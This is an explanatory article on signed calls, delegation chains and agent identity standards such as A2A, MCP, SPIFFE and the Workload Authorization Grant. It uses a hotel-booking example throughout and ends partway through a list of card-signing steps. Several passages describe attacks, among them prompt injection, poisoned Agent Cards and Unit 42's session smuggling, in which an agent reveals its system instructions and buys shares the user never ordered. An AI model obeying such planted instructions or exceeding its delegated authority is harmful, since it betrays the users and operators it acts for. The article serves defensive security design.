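# Signed calls and verifiable delegation between AI agents

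## What signed calls and delegation are

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that acts by calling tools, online services or other agents. Each request it sends is a call, and an agent that receives one has to decide whether to act on it. A signed call carries a digital signature, which lets the receiver check whose key produced the signature and whether anyone altered the request on the way. Delegation means giving another party limited authority to act on one's behalf while that party's own identity stays visible. Verifiable delegation combines the two, so an agent at the end of a chain of requests can check that a particular person allowed the action, and within what limits.

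Suppose Maya needs a hotel in Lisbon. She lets her assistant, an agent, spend up to $600 on one until 18:00 on Friday. The assistant does not book hotels, so it hands the job to another company's booking agent and passes on authority to spend up to $400. The booking agent finds a room and asks a payment agent, at a third company, to pay $380. Maya is the principal, the person on whose authority the agents act, and the companies that run the agents are their operators. The payment agent has never dealt with Maya and has only the booking agent's message asking it to send $380 to a hotel.

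The sums shrink at each step. An agent may pass on all or part of the authority it received, but never more. This rule is called narrowing here and attenuation in the technical literature. It applies to every limit on the authority, so the booking agent cannot move the deadline to Saturday or spend the money on a hire car. The delegation chain is the ordered record of who passed which authority to whom, from Maya to the agent making the call. Even if every link follows the rule, the total can still exceed the original limit. If the assistant gave $400 each to two booking agents, both grants would be valid under the rule, but together they would exceed Maya's limit by $200, so somebody also has to keep track of the total.

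### What travels between agents

Two open protocols (agreed rules for the form and order of messages) cover the exchanges in this example. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries work from one agent to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Google published A2A in April 2025. Since August 2026, both have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

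*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects that A2A standardises. An Agent Card is a file at a fixed address on the agent's web domain that lists its name, skills, addresses and login requirements. A Message holds text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". An Artifact is the task's output. Maya's assistant would read the booking agent's card, send a message asking for a room in Lisbon, follow the task through its states and collect the reservation as an artifact. It would not see the booking agent's model, memory, tools or plan, because the protocol treats the other agent as opaque.

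The booking agent uses MCP to search a hotel database. The agent's side is a client, the database sits behind a server, and the two exchange short structured messages in a common format. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that the client need not learn each tool's private interface and that an operator can log every tool call in a uniform way. *A2A and MCP*, from the A2A Project, describes how the two protocols fit together, with agents talking to one another over A2A and each using MCP for its own tools.

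### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing "$380" to "$880" gives a completely different value, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same value. A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign, the sender typically hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. The receiver hashes the bytes that arrived and checks the signature with the public key. The check succeeds only if the bytes are unchanged and the keys belong together, but it doesn't show whose public key it is. For that, browsers and other software can use a certificate, a statement signed by a third party that a public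 key belongs to a named person, company or web domain. Checking a certificate means checking another signature, so the receiver must already trust some signers, in practice a list of authorities it accepted beforehand. A signed message stays readable unless someone also encrypts it.

### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Security engineers distinguish between authentication, authorization and delegation. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may do what it asks. The payment agent might authenticate the booking agent, find it on a list of businesses that may request payments, and pay, without either check involving Maya. To link the payment to her, the payment agent also needs evidence of delegation, which shows that authority over this money started with Maya, was passed to the booking agent, and covers $380.

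Delegation also differs from impersonation, a contrast that Trent (2026) draws in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* for services behind a gateway. Under impersonation, the service receives only the user's identity, as though Maya had called in person, and nobody can tell afterwards that an agent was involved. Delegation preserves both identities and the relation between them. A third arrangement, which is easy to build, gives the service only the agent's identity. Trent, writing as a practitioner and without measurements, says the user's identity is usually lost over two hops, when one agent hands a task to another, which then calls a tool under its own service account. Limits that depended on the user's identity are lost with it. In his example, an agent can export 50,000 customer records because the service account can.

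### The four questions

When the request for $380 arrives, the payment agent faces four questions.

1. Who sent this?
2. Is it intact and new?
3. Whose authority covers it?
4. Are its factual claims true?

With a plain signature, the booking agent signs the payment request and nothing else. If the payment agent knows whose public key it is using to check the signature, it can tell that the request is intact and was signed with the booking agent's private key, though a thief with a copy of that key could have signed it.

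A valid signature does not show that the request is new. A copy sent an hour later has the same bytes and the same signature, and a payment agent that checked only the signature would pay the hotel $760. To catch such a replay, the signed bytes must include a value such as a time or a one-off number, and the receiver must check that value against what it has already seen.

The plain signature also doesn't establish Maya's authority. The booking agent can write "Maya allows this" and sign it, but that proves only that the booking agent wrote it. The payment agent needs evidence that traces back to Maya and to the assistant. It also has to check that $380 is within the $400 limit, that $400 is within the $600 limit, and that the payment is for a hotel in Lisbon and made before 18:00 on Friday. Signatures can provide the evidence, but they have to be other parties' signatures on other statements.

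A signature can't show that the claims are true. The hotel may not exist, or the account number may belong to somebody else. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates verifiability from accuracy, since a receiver can confirm that a record came unaltered from its author, but the author may still have made a mistake. If a third party vouches for the facts, the receiver has to rely on that party to check them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. It cites research by Edelman in 2009 that found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

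The booking agent can also make an ordinary mistake. If it reserves a room in the wrong Lisbon, such as Lisbon, Maine, every signature in the chain may still be valid, and the booking may still be within every limit Maya explicitly set.

### Why agents make this harder

Businesses signed requests between their computers long before language models existed. But an ordinary program makes the calls a programmer wrote into it, while an agent's model chooses its calls at run time based on its input. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, stresses that this input includes retrieved documents, tool outputs and other agents' messages, any of which an attacker may have written. For example, a hotel's web page can contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The booking agent might then use its own genuine key to sign a request Maya would never have wanted.

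Muruaga concludes that the damage from such an attack depends mainly on what the agent is permitted to do. An agent that can't send anything outside the company can't leak documents, whatever text it reads. This seems the best argument for narrowing, since it holds even when the model fails. But narrowing only limits the size of the loss. A deceived booking agent with a $400 limit can't spend $600, but it can still pay $380 to a fraudulent hotel.

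Agents also deal with strangers, whereas a company's older systems mostly talk to partners whose engineers have met, or at least exchanged contracts and keys. A2A is meant for agents that find each other by reading cards. An undated directory, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, counts 421 providers that publish a card, of which 258 conform to the current specification. The card is the agent's own advertisement, and Ghumare compares its list of example requests to product copy. An agent found this way may then recruit other agents that the first caller never chose and may never hear about.

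### From identity to delegated authority

Researchers argued for giving agents checkable identities before most of the technology for doing so existed. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. They chose the instance rather than the model because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would hold a unique identifier and information such as the company running the system, past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different companies, to make scam phone calls. Investigators could follow the links between IDs from a single call back to the original agent and its user.

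They also considered how such an ID could fail: someone might alter it in transit, forge one in another author's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. They suggested digital signatures to guard against forgery, with a trusted third party confirming who owns the key. They recommended only limited experiments, most warranted where AI systems move money or contact people. They worried that an ID could let outsiders track an agent and, through it, the person it works for.

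The 2025 paper widened the idea to "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems outside the agent that shape its dealings with others. One component, identity binding, authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it when, for example, a court needs it. Chan and colleagues concede that even the threat of exposure could deter whistleblowers, and they do not want identity binding everywhere.

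They also found existing credentials inadequate. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, issues access tokens for particular services, and they say such a token cannot link an agent's activity across services or tie a sub-agent to the agent that created it. This is a fair description of ordinary OAuth tokens but too strong for the whole family of standards. Muruaga notes that an extension called token exchange can record a chain of acting parties, but he says it lacks a mechanism that computes and enforces a smaller grant at every step.

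Chan and his co-authors mainly wanted someone to hold responsible, while Tomašev and colleagues, in February 2026, focused on authority. They define delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. An agent that passes on part of its work must pass on only the permissions that part requires, so that a compromised agent at the edge of the network cannot do damage everywhere. Every participant, human or machine, should sign its messages. Liability runs back up the chain. If the hotel booking goes wrong, the assistant's side holds the booking agent liable, and the booking agent holds whomever it hired liable. When a chain grows too long for anyone to supervise, an agent would have to accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and get fresh authority from the human.

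They also warn of a problem that applies to any system of signatures. Current models tend to carry out whatever their safety training does not forbid, so each agent in a long chain may simply forward a slightly wrong instruction to the next. They propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests, which requires judgement rather than cryptography.

The protocols of early 2026 did not meet these requirements. By their account, MCP gave a caller either full use of a tool or none, and did not support deep delegation chains. A2A had no standard place to attach a chain of signatures. The remedies they sketch are illustrations, and all three papers rely on reasoning and analogy rather than trials of a working system.

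A2A's version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published that August, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, described using the protocol for a multi-agent assistant. They reported that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. In the Lisbon example, the request for $380 could arrive correctly formed but without any mention of Maya. Eon's team would still choose A2A again.

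## Attacks and failures that signing is meant to prevent

Each check that the payment agent makes on the $380 request guards against a particular failure. Several of these failures appear in a list of the ten main security risks of AI agents that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links the list to real incidents. It cites leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope ("identity and privilege abuse") and forged messages that misdirected whole groups of agents ("insecure inter-agent communication"). Signing does little to prevent some other risks on the list, such as poisoned memory.

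### Impersonating an agent

An attacker sends the payment agent a request for $380 and puts the booking agent's name on it. If the payment agent checks only the name, it pays. It can detect the forgery by checking the request's signature against a public key that it already knows belongs to the booking agent.

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and exchange messages, identified each agent only by a secret login token, so anyone with the token could post as that agent. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Access rules normally make such a key harmless, but Moltbook had not set them, so the key gave access to the whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Wiz also edited an existing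 post to prove that outsiders could change the site's content. It contacted Moltbook on 31 January 2026, and the last repair came about three hours later.

Signing could have prevented most of the impersonation. If every agent had signed its posts with a private key that stayed on its operator's machine, Moltbook would have needed to store only public keys, which a thief can't use to forge signatures. An edited post would have failed signature verification. Readers would have had to get the public keys from somewhere other than Moltbook's database, though, because an outsider who could edit posts there could also replace the keys. Signatures would not have kept the emails and messages private or shown which accounts were really AI. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and Wiz found that a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak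 concluded in Fortune (2026) that the agent internet has "no clear identity".

Impostors can also get themselves approved. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* that criminals were spoofing agents to get into companies' systems, and warned readers to be careful which agents they approve. If an administrator approves an impostor's key, the impostor's calls will pass every later signature check.

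### Substituting an Agent Card

Maya's assistant looks for a booking agent and finds a card with the right name and skills, but the address on the card belongs to an attacker. The assistant then sends the job, and the authority to spend $400, to the attacker. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists such look-alike cards among the threats to A2A, along with addresses that differ from the real one by a typo.

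A signed card lets the assistant check which publisher's key signed it. The assistant must also compare that publisher with the one it meant to hire, since a look-alike can validly sign its own card.

Some attacks would pass a signature check because the card is exactly what its publisher wrote. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a malicious agent that hides instructions in its card. If the calling agent's software pastes the card into the model's input, the model may follow the instructions as though they came from its own operator. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a rogue agent that abuses its card to win every task on offer. The operator of Maya's assistant has to treat the card as untrusted text, whoever signed it.

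Unit 42 demonstrated a related attack in October 2025, which it calls agent session smuggling. It built a financial assistant that passed a request for market news over A2A to a research assistant that Unit 42 had made malicious. Before returning the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them and revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another test, hidden instructions led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use the technique.

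Signing would not have prevented either result, because the research assistant was the agent it claimed to be and could have signed every message. Unit 42 recommends signed cards to prevent impersonation but accepts that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. It considers the most effective defence to be human approval given through a channel that the model cannot influence. A grant limited to the request for news might also have blocked the share purchase, if the trading tool had refused orders outside that grant. It would have done less to prevent the leak, because the financial assistant disclosed the information in conversation.

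### Altering or replaying a call

Somebody between the booking agent and the payment agent could change $380 to $880, or change the hotel's account number. An encrypted connection protects the request only between the two machines it connects, so if the request passes through a gateway that decrypts and forwards it, whoever controls the gateway can rewrite it. The payment agent can detect the change by checking the booking agent's signature, provided that the signature covers every field that matters. If it covered only the amount, somebody could still change the account number undetected.

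A one-off number in each request lets the payment agent refuse a copied request, but an attacker may send the copy to a different payment agent, which has no record of the number. The signed bytes therefore also have to name the intended receiver.

An attacker can reuse an old grant of authority just as they can reuse an old payment request. Suppose Maya cancels the trip on Thursday, and on Friday morning somebody resends Wednesday's signed permission to spend $400. The signature is still valid and the deadline has not passed. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, in its account of the OWASP entry, describes this case as stale delegation messages that restore access the sender no longer has. Expiry times limit how long this attack works, but to catch it before the deadline, the payment agent needs to check whether Maya has cancelled.

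### Using a stolen bearer token

Many services identify callers by a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. If the payment agent accepts such a token from the booking agent, a thief who copies it can order payments too, and the payment agent can't tell the thief's requests from the booking agent's.

Tokens and keys are often easy to copy. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most MCP servers get long-term keys for other services from command-line arguments or environment variables, often filled in from a configuration file on the user's computer. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab worked this way. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a March 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". SecureW2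 has a commercial interest in certificates, but the draft's reasons are sound: static keys don't identify anyone, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace.

Proof of possession addresses token theft. The issuer ties the token to a key pair, and the caller must sign each request with the private key, which a thief who has only the token cannot do.

The largest known case involved Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the company Salesloft. Customers had given Drift OAuth tokens to let it reach their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how an attacker used stolen tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies and searched it for passwords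 and keys. The attacker also used other stolen tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

Whether signing would have prevented this depends on where Drift would have kept the private keys. If Salesforce had required a fresh signature with each request, the tokens alone would have been useless. But Salesloft said, in a statement reported by CyberScoop, that the intruder took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment. If the keys had been stored there too, the intruder could have copied both. Keys kept in hardware that signs requests without releasing them would have been much harder to steal, though an intruder might still have used them while inside. Salesloft had not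 explained how the intruder entered that environment or why the tokens were there, so outsiders cannot tell which outcome was more likely. In either case, tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the loss.

### The confused deputy

The payment agent serves many customers, and its operator allows it to draw on all of their accounts. A stranger's agent asks it to pay a hotel $380 from Maya's account. The payment goes through because the payment agent is allowed to use that account, even though the stranger is not and has stolen no credentials.

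A program in this position is a confused deputy. The name comes from an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, at the computer-rental company Tymshare, a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

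Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and no way to specify which one it was using. Blocking the compiler from writing to the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had a legitimate right to write there. Tymshare's engineers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

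His preferred remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

The payment agent can make the equivalent check by requiring evidence of authority over Maya's account with the request, and deciding based on that evidence instead of its own permissions. A signature on the request is not enough, because the stranger's agent can honestly sign under its own name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it means to be free from confused deputy attacks. Even with capabilities, if the payment agent holds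 grants from two customers at once and a language model picks between them, it can pick the wrong one.

A version of this problem arises in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where some servers act as go-betweens for an outside service and use one fixed identity for all their clients. Once Maya has approved the go-between, the outside service may not ask her again, and an attacker's client can try to use her earlier consent. MCP's security rules therefore require such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards the request. The arrangement is common. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found that 81 connected onward to another service in the user's name.

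### Authority that grows as agents pass it on

Suppose a booking agent has authority to spend $400 but signs a grant that lets a payment agent spend $4,000. The signature is genuine, so a payment agent that sees only this grant has no reason to refuse. The payment agent needs the whole delegation chain so that it can reject any grant larger than the one before it.

Authority often grows without anyone writing a false grant. An agent may use a credential with more power than its task requires. OWASP's entry on privilege abuse, as summarized in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, covers agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access". If Maya gave the assistant her own banking login, it could spend her savings as well as the $600, and comparing grants would not reveal this because none would exist. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating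 You* (2026) adds that she could not then revoke the assistant's access without revoking her own.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a protocol to close the gap that Tomašev and colleagues found in how MCP and A2A handle delegation.

### Disputes over who ordered an action

The hotel has been paid, but Maya says she never asked for the booking, and the booking company says she did. If the assistant impersonated Maya by using her own token, the logs name only her whether she gave the order, the assistant misunderstood her, or a web page deceived the assistant, so they cannot settle the dispute.

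Signed records from each party can narrow the dispute. Maya's signed grant shows what she allowed, the assistant's signed grant shows what it passed on, and the booking agent's signed request shows what it asked for. The signatures have to come from key pairs. If two parties authenticate messages with a shared secret, either could have written any message, and a third party can't tell from the record which of them did. Even with key-pair signatures, Maya can still claim that somebody stole her key.

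A signature can also make a false record of delegation more convincing. According to Darinor, a message to the IETF's OAuth working group on 26 February 2026 disclosed an attack called delegation chain splicing. A compromised go-between takes genuine tokens from two separate delegations and presents them together to an authorization server, the service that issues access tokens. The server then signs a new token recording a delegation that never happened. In the Lisbon example, the token might show that Maya had authorised an agent that worked for another customer. A proposed defence has every party sign a receipt that links back to the original consent, so that links from different chains cannot be joined.

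### How exposed deployments are

These checks help only where a service makes them, and many services do not verify who is calling. In *Exposing the Unseen*, a 2025 report for the security company Knostic, Goldberg's team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 1,862 MCP servers. They checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to a caller who had not logged in. The report is the source of a widely repeated claim, cited by Prakash, that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers found none with authentication.

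The result covers 119 servers and is less surprising given how the team found them. The search selected servers that answered an opening message without a login, so it probably missed well-protected ones. The scan is good evidence that many open servers existed, but a poor basis for estimating what share of all servers were open.

Another common figure comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which the security company Astrix published on 15 October 2025. It reports that 53% of more than 5,200 servers relied on static keys or tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix had a language model classify the introductory README files of 5,205 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and did not contact any running servers. About 30% of the projects did not contain a real server, so the percentages seem to rest on roughly 3,600. The model could not identify the type of credential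 in another 26.4%. Unlike Knostic's study, this one mostly concerns the credentials that a server uses to reach other services. A server can hold a static key for GitHub while letting anyone on the internet call it.

The May 2026 count by Zhou and colleagues is a better guide to live servers. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines, sent each an opening MCP message, and identified 7,973 working servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that did not belong. Of the working servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

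A newer and smaller study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), found lower use of OAuth. Of the 414 servers it tested in July 2026, 91.8% did not use OAuth. Some of those may have required a static key, so the figure is not comparable with the 40.55% that required no authentication. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, so any count goes out of date quickly.

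The number of MCP servers that strangers can reach has grown fast. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 in its data by 6 May, though part of the rise came from a scanner that had started only on 24 April. Based on their tool names, 61 of the services in the April count handled travel and booking, and nine handled payments. Outsiders are already searching for such servers. In 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center published an analysis of two weeks of logs from one small web host. Somebody had systematically probed the host for MCP servers, although it ran none.

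This is partly due to MCP's history. Its first version, in November 2024, was mainly for tools on the user's own computer and did not require authentication. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the standard method for servers reached over the web, but operators can still leave authentication out. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that do use OAuth and found 325 security flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

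## Giving each agent a name and a key

A successful signature check shows the payment agent which key signed the request for $380. The agent still needs a reliable link from that key to a name such as "the booking agent", and it must be clear what the name refers to.

### What the name refers to

The name could belong to the language model, to the program the booking company built around it, to one running copy of that program (an instance), to the company that operates it, or to Maya. In ordinary speech "the agent" can mean the model, the program or the instance, and confusing them leads to faulty security rules.

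If the payment agent admits callers by the model they run on, it keeps almost nobody out, because many unrelated companies build on the same model and an attacker can rent it too. Admitting callers by program is better, but a hijacked instance of the program then looks the same as a healthy one. The standards are vague on this point. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on a discussion at a recent IETF meeting about the client identifiers that OAuth assigns to software. She concedes that people in her field have not always distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it.

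Companies often let several agents share one key or service account. Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a product announcement, lists the consequences: the receiving system can't identify which agent is calling, agents often get more access than they need, and cutting off one agent means replacing the key for all of them.

Naming each instance solves these problems but creates others. If an instance starts a sub-agent, the service has to decide whether to require the sub-agent's name, its parent's, or both. If an operator reuses a retired agent's name, the new agent may inherit the old one's permissions, and the logs will list both agents' actions under one name.

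| The name refers to | What a receiver can do with it | What it reveals about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Allow for its known weaknesses | Almost nothing |
| The program | Recognise the product and its known bugs | Little, unless the product serves a particular need, such as a disability |
| The instance | Trace or cut off one agent | A history of her requests, if the same instance serves her for months |
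| The operator | Send a bill or a complaint | Little if it has many customers, but her identity if she runs the agent herself |
| The user | Apply her permissions or hold her responsible | Her identity |

Flanagan argues that the right choice depends on why a service wants the name. Deciding who should be held responsible for a mistake requires knowing which parties were involved and what authority each had, but a service may need much less information to keep out malicious traffic. She adds that a service can verify an agent's authority for an action without necessarily learning who granted it.

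Her main worry is privacy. Somebody who watches Maya's browsing might learn that she visited several airline websites, while somebody who sees her agent's instructions might learn that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs all of that, but if every service sees the same agent identifier, the services can combine their records.

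A long-lived instance name helps an auditor link an agent's records across services, but it helps a data broker do the same. As a partial remedy, the operator can give each service a different identifier for the same agent and keep the list of which identifiers belong together private. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, already offers separate identifiers for people. Even with separate identifiers, two services could still match Maya's records by her travel dates.

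### Workload identity

Microsoft's *Workload identities* (2026) defines a workload identity as an identity assigned to software, such as an application, script or container, so that it can authenticate to other services. The best-known open standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE ID consists of a trust domain, such as the booking company's production systems, and a path that identifies the program. The program receives its ID inside a short-lived certificate or signed token. Helper software on the same machine uses the operating system to identify the calling process and checks it against rules that administrators have set, so the program doesn't need a password to get its ID.

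The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing related standards for software that spans several systems. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) applies the group's architecture to agents in four steps.

1. The agent sends its public key to a proxy on its own machine, along with a signature showing that it holds the private key.
2. The proxy gathers evidence from the operating system and hardware about the state of the agent, and forwards it with the request to an identity server.
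3. The identity server checks the evidence and issues a credential for the agent.
4. The proxy passes the credential to the agent.

A receiver that accepts the credential trusts the identity server and the evidence behind it. The evidence can show that the expected software is running, but not that its model is behaving well. A booking agent that has just read a hotel's planted instructions would still get its credential renewed. The payment agent at a different company also can't rely on the credential until its operator accepts the booking company's identity server.

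The credential still doesn't mention Maya. Ni and Liu propose a dual-identity credential that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. In their example, a campus network would treat an unknown agent as a guest, but could give an agent representing Alice from research and development the same access as her department.

There are several ways to get the owner's signature, and each has its own weak point. The owner can sign the agent's request on her own computer, perhaps with a hardware key, but a rogue agent might talk her into approving something harmful. A company can route all requests through a gateway that inspects and signs them, but an attacker who takes over the gateway can forge approvals for every agent behind it. The identity server can also pause and send the owner a challenge to sign.

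Whichever way the owner signs, everyone who checks the credential learns who she is. Her signature shows that the agent is hers, but not that she approved a payment of $380.

*AI Agent Authorization* (2026), another internet draft, uses SPIFFE for the agent's identity and adds separate components for consent and audit. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines WIMSE with OAuth in a broader architecture called AIMS.

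### Keys published under a web domain

A company with a website can publish its public keys there. The booking company creates a key pair, gives it an identifier, and puts the public key in a file on its domain. When it signs something, it includes the key's identifier. The payment agent downloads the file over an encrypted connection and uses the key with that identifier to check the signature. The company can replace a key by editing the file.

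This arrangement needs no new authority, but the payment agent implicitly trusts the certificate authority that issued the website's certificate, the domain name system, and everyone who can edit that file. An intruder with access to the web server can add their own key. If the company lets the domain lapse, the next buyer can publish new keys under the old name. A look-alike domain can also have valid keys.

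### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without asking a central registry. It begins with "did", followed by the name of a method and a value specific to that method. The method determines how a receiver finds the DID document, which lists the owner's public keys.

What the receiver has to trust depends on the method. With `did:key`, the identifier encodes the public key, so the receiver has nothing to look up, but the owner can't change the key without changing the identifier. With `did:web`, the receiver fetches the document from a web domain, so it relies on the domain system again. Other methods store the document on a blockchain, so the receiver relies on the blockchain's rules and on the software it uses to read the blockchain.

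A DID shows that the same key holder has returned, but anyone can create many DIDs. A verifiable credential connects a DID to facts about its owner. For instance, a travel regulator could sign a statement that a DID belongs to a licensed agency. The booking agent would present that statement and sign a fresh challenge with its own key. The payment agent would check both signatures and decide whether it trusts the regulator about licensing. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026) builds agent identity on DIDs and adds a consent process modelled on OAuth.

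Credentials can also limit what an agent reveals. Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) object in *SD Agent* that an ordinary Agent Card shows every skill to anyone who asks, and that presenting the same card everywhere lets services track the agent. In their design, a registry signs a card in which a hash replaces each field the agent may want to hide. The registry computes the hash from the field's name, its value and a random number called a salt, which stops outsiders from testing guesses at the value. To reveal a field, the agent hands over the value and the salt. The receiver recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the signed card.

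This hides an agent's skills well, but it hides the agent's identity less well than the draft claims. The card always shows the agent's identifier, which must stay the same when the registry issues a new card. Two hotels that compared their cards would see that the same agent had visited both, although Nandakumar and Jennings promise that different services cannot link an agent's visits.

### The Workload Authorization Grant

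A company may run hundreds of agents on someone else's platform. The first draft of *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), published in August, describes why those agents often share a key. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't the administrator who can issue credentials for the services it will use, so nobody issues a separate credential for each agent. Carleton, Campbell and three others wrote the November version (2026). The five work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity.

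The proposed solution combines workload identity with keys published on the web. An administrator configures a service's authorization server once to trust the agent platform. Whenever an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement identifying the agent, which the agent presents to the authorization server. The server checks the signature against the platform's published keys, applies its own policy and returns an access token. A new agent needs no extra setup because the server doesn't reject agents merely for being unfamiliar.

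The agent's identifier is an arbitrary string that the platform never reassigns. Under the August version, the identifier stays the same when the agent is renamed, and services may not read any meaning into it. The signed statement also includes the intended recipient, a unique number and an expiry time, which is five minutes after issue in Carleton's example.

The statement in the same example also raises a privacy problem. It includes the agent's display name, "Support Triage Agent", its groups and roles, and a code for the chat channel where it works, so an outside service learns something about the customer's internal organisation. That may be acceptable for a company's support agent, but a similar statement about a person's own assistant would reveal much more.

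The design gives each agent a name but doesn't require it to have a key. The platform signs instead, so a receiver has to trust the platform not to sign for the wrong agent, and an attacker who stole the platform's signing key could impersonate any of a customer's agents. In the August version, the signed statement was also a bearer credential, and Carleton listed proof of possession as an open issue.

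Anthropic announced beta support on 8 December 2026 in two products, Claude Managed Agents and Claude Tag. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept the grants in their MCP servers. Anthropic calls the grant an open standard, but the November document is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it includes a note that it does not describe "a shipped or committed design". A form of the design was in use five weeks later, so early adopters will probably face changes.

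The draft also doesn't cover agents acting for a user. The booking agent could use a grant to access a hotel database under its own name, but the grant wouldn't show the payment agent that Maya had allowed anything. Carleton, Campbell and their co-authors expect other mechanisms to supply that evidence, with the agent recorded as the party that acts.

### Signing an Agent Card

Maya's assistant may know nothing about the booking agent except what is in its Agent Card. As Ghumare explains in the second part of his A2A guide, version 0.3 of the protocol added a signature field to the card, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check signatures. The publisher signs the card in five steps.

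1. It finishes the card, then sets aside the signature field and any fields that hold only default values.
2. It rewrites the card in canonical JSON. JSON is the text format of the card, and the canonical form fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers appear.
3. It writes a header with the signing algorithm, the key's identifier and, optionally, a web address for the public keys.
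4. It encodes the header and the canonical card as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result.
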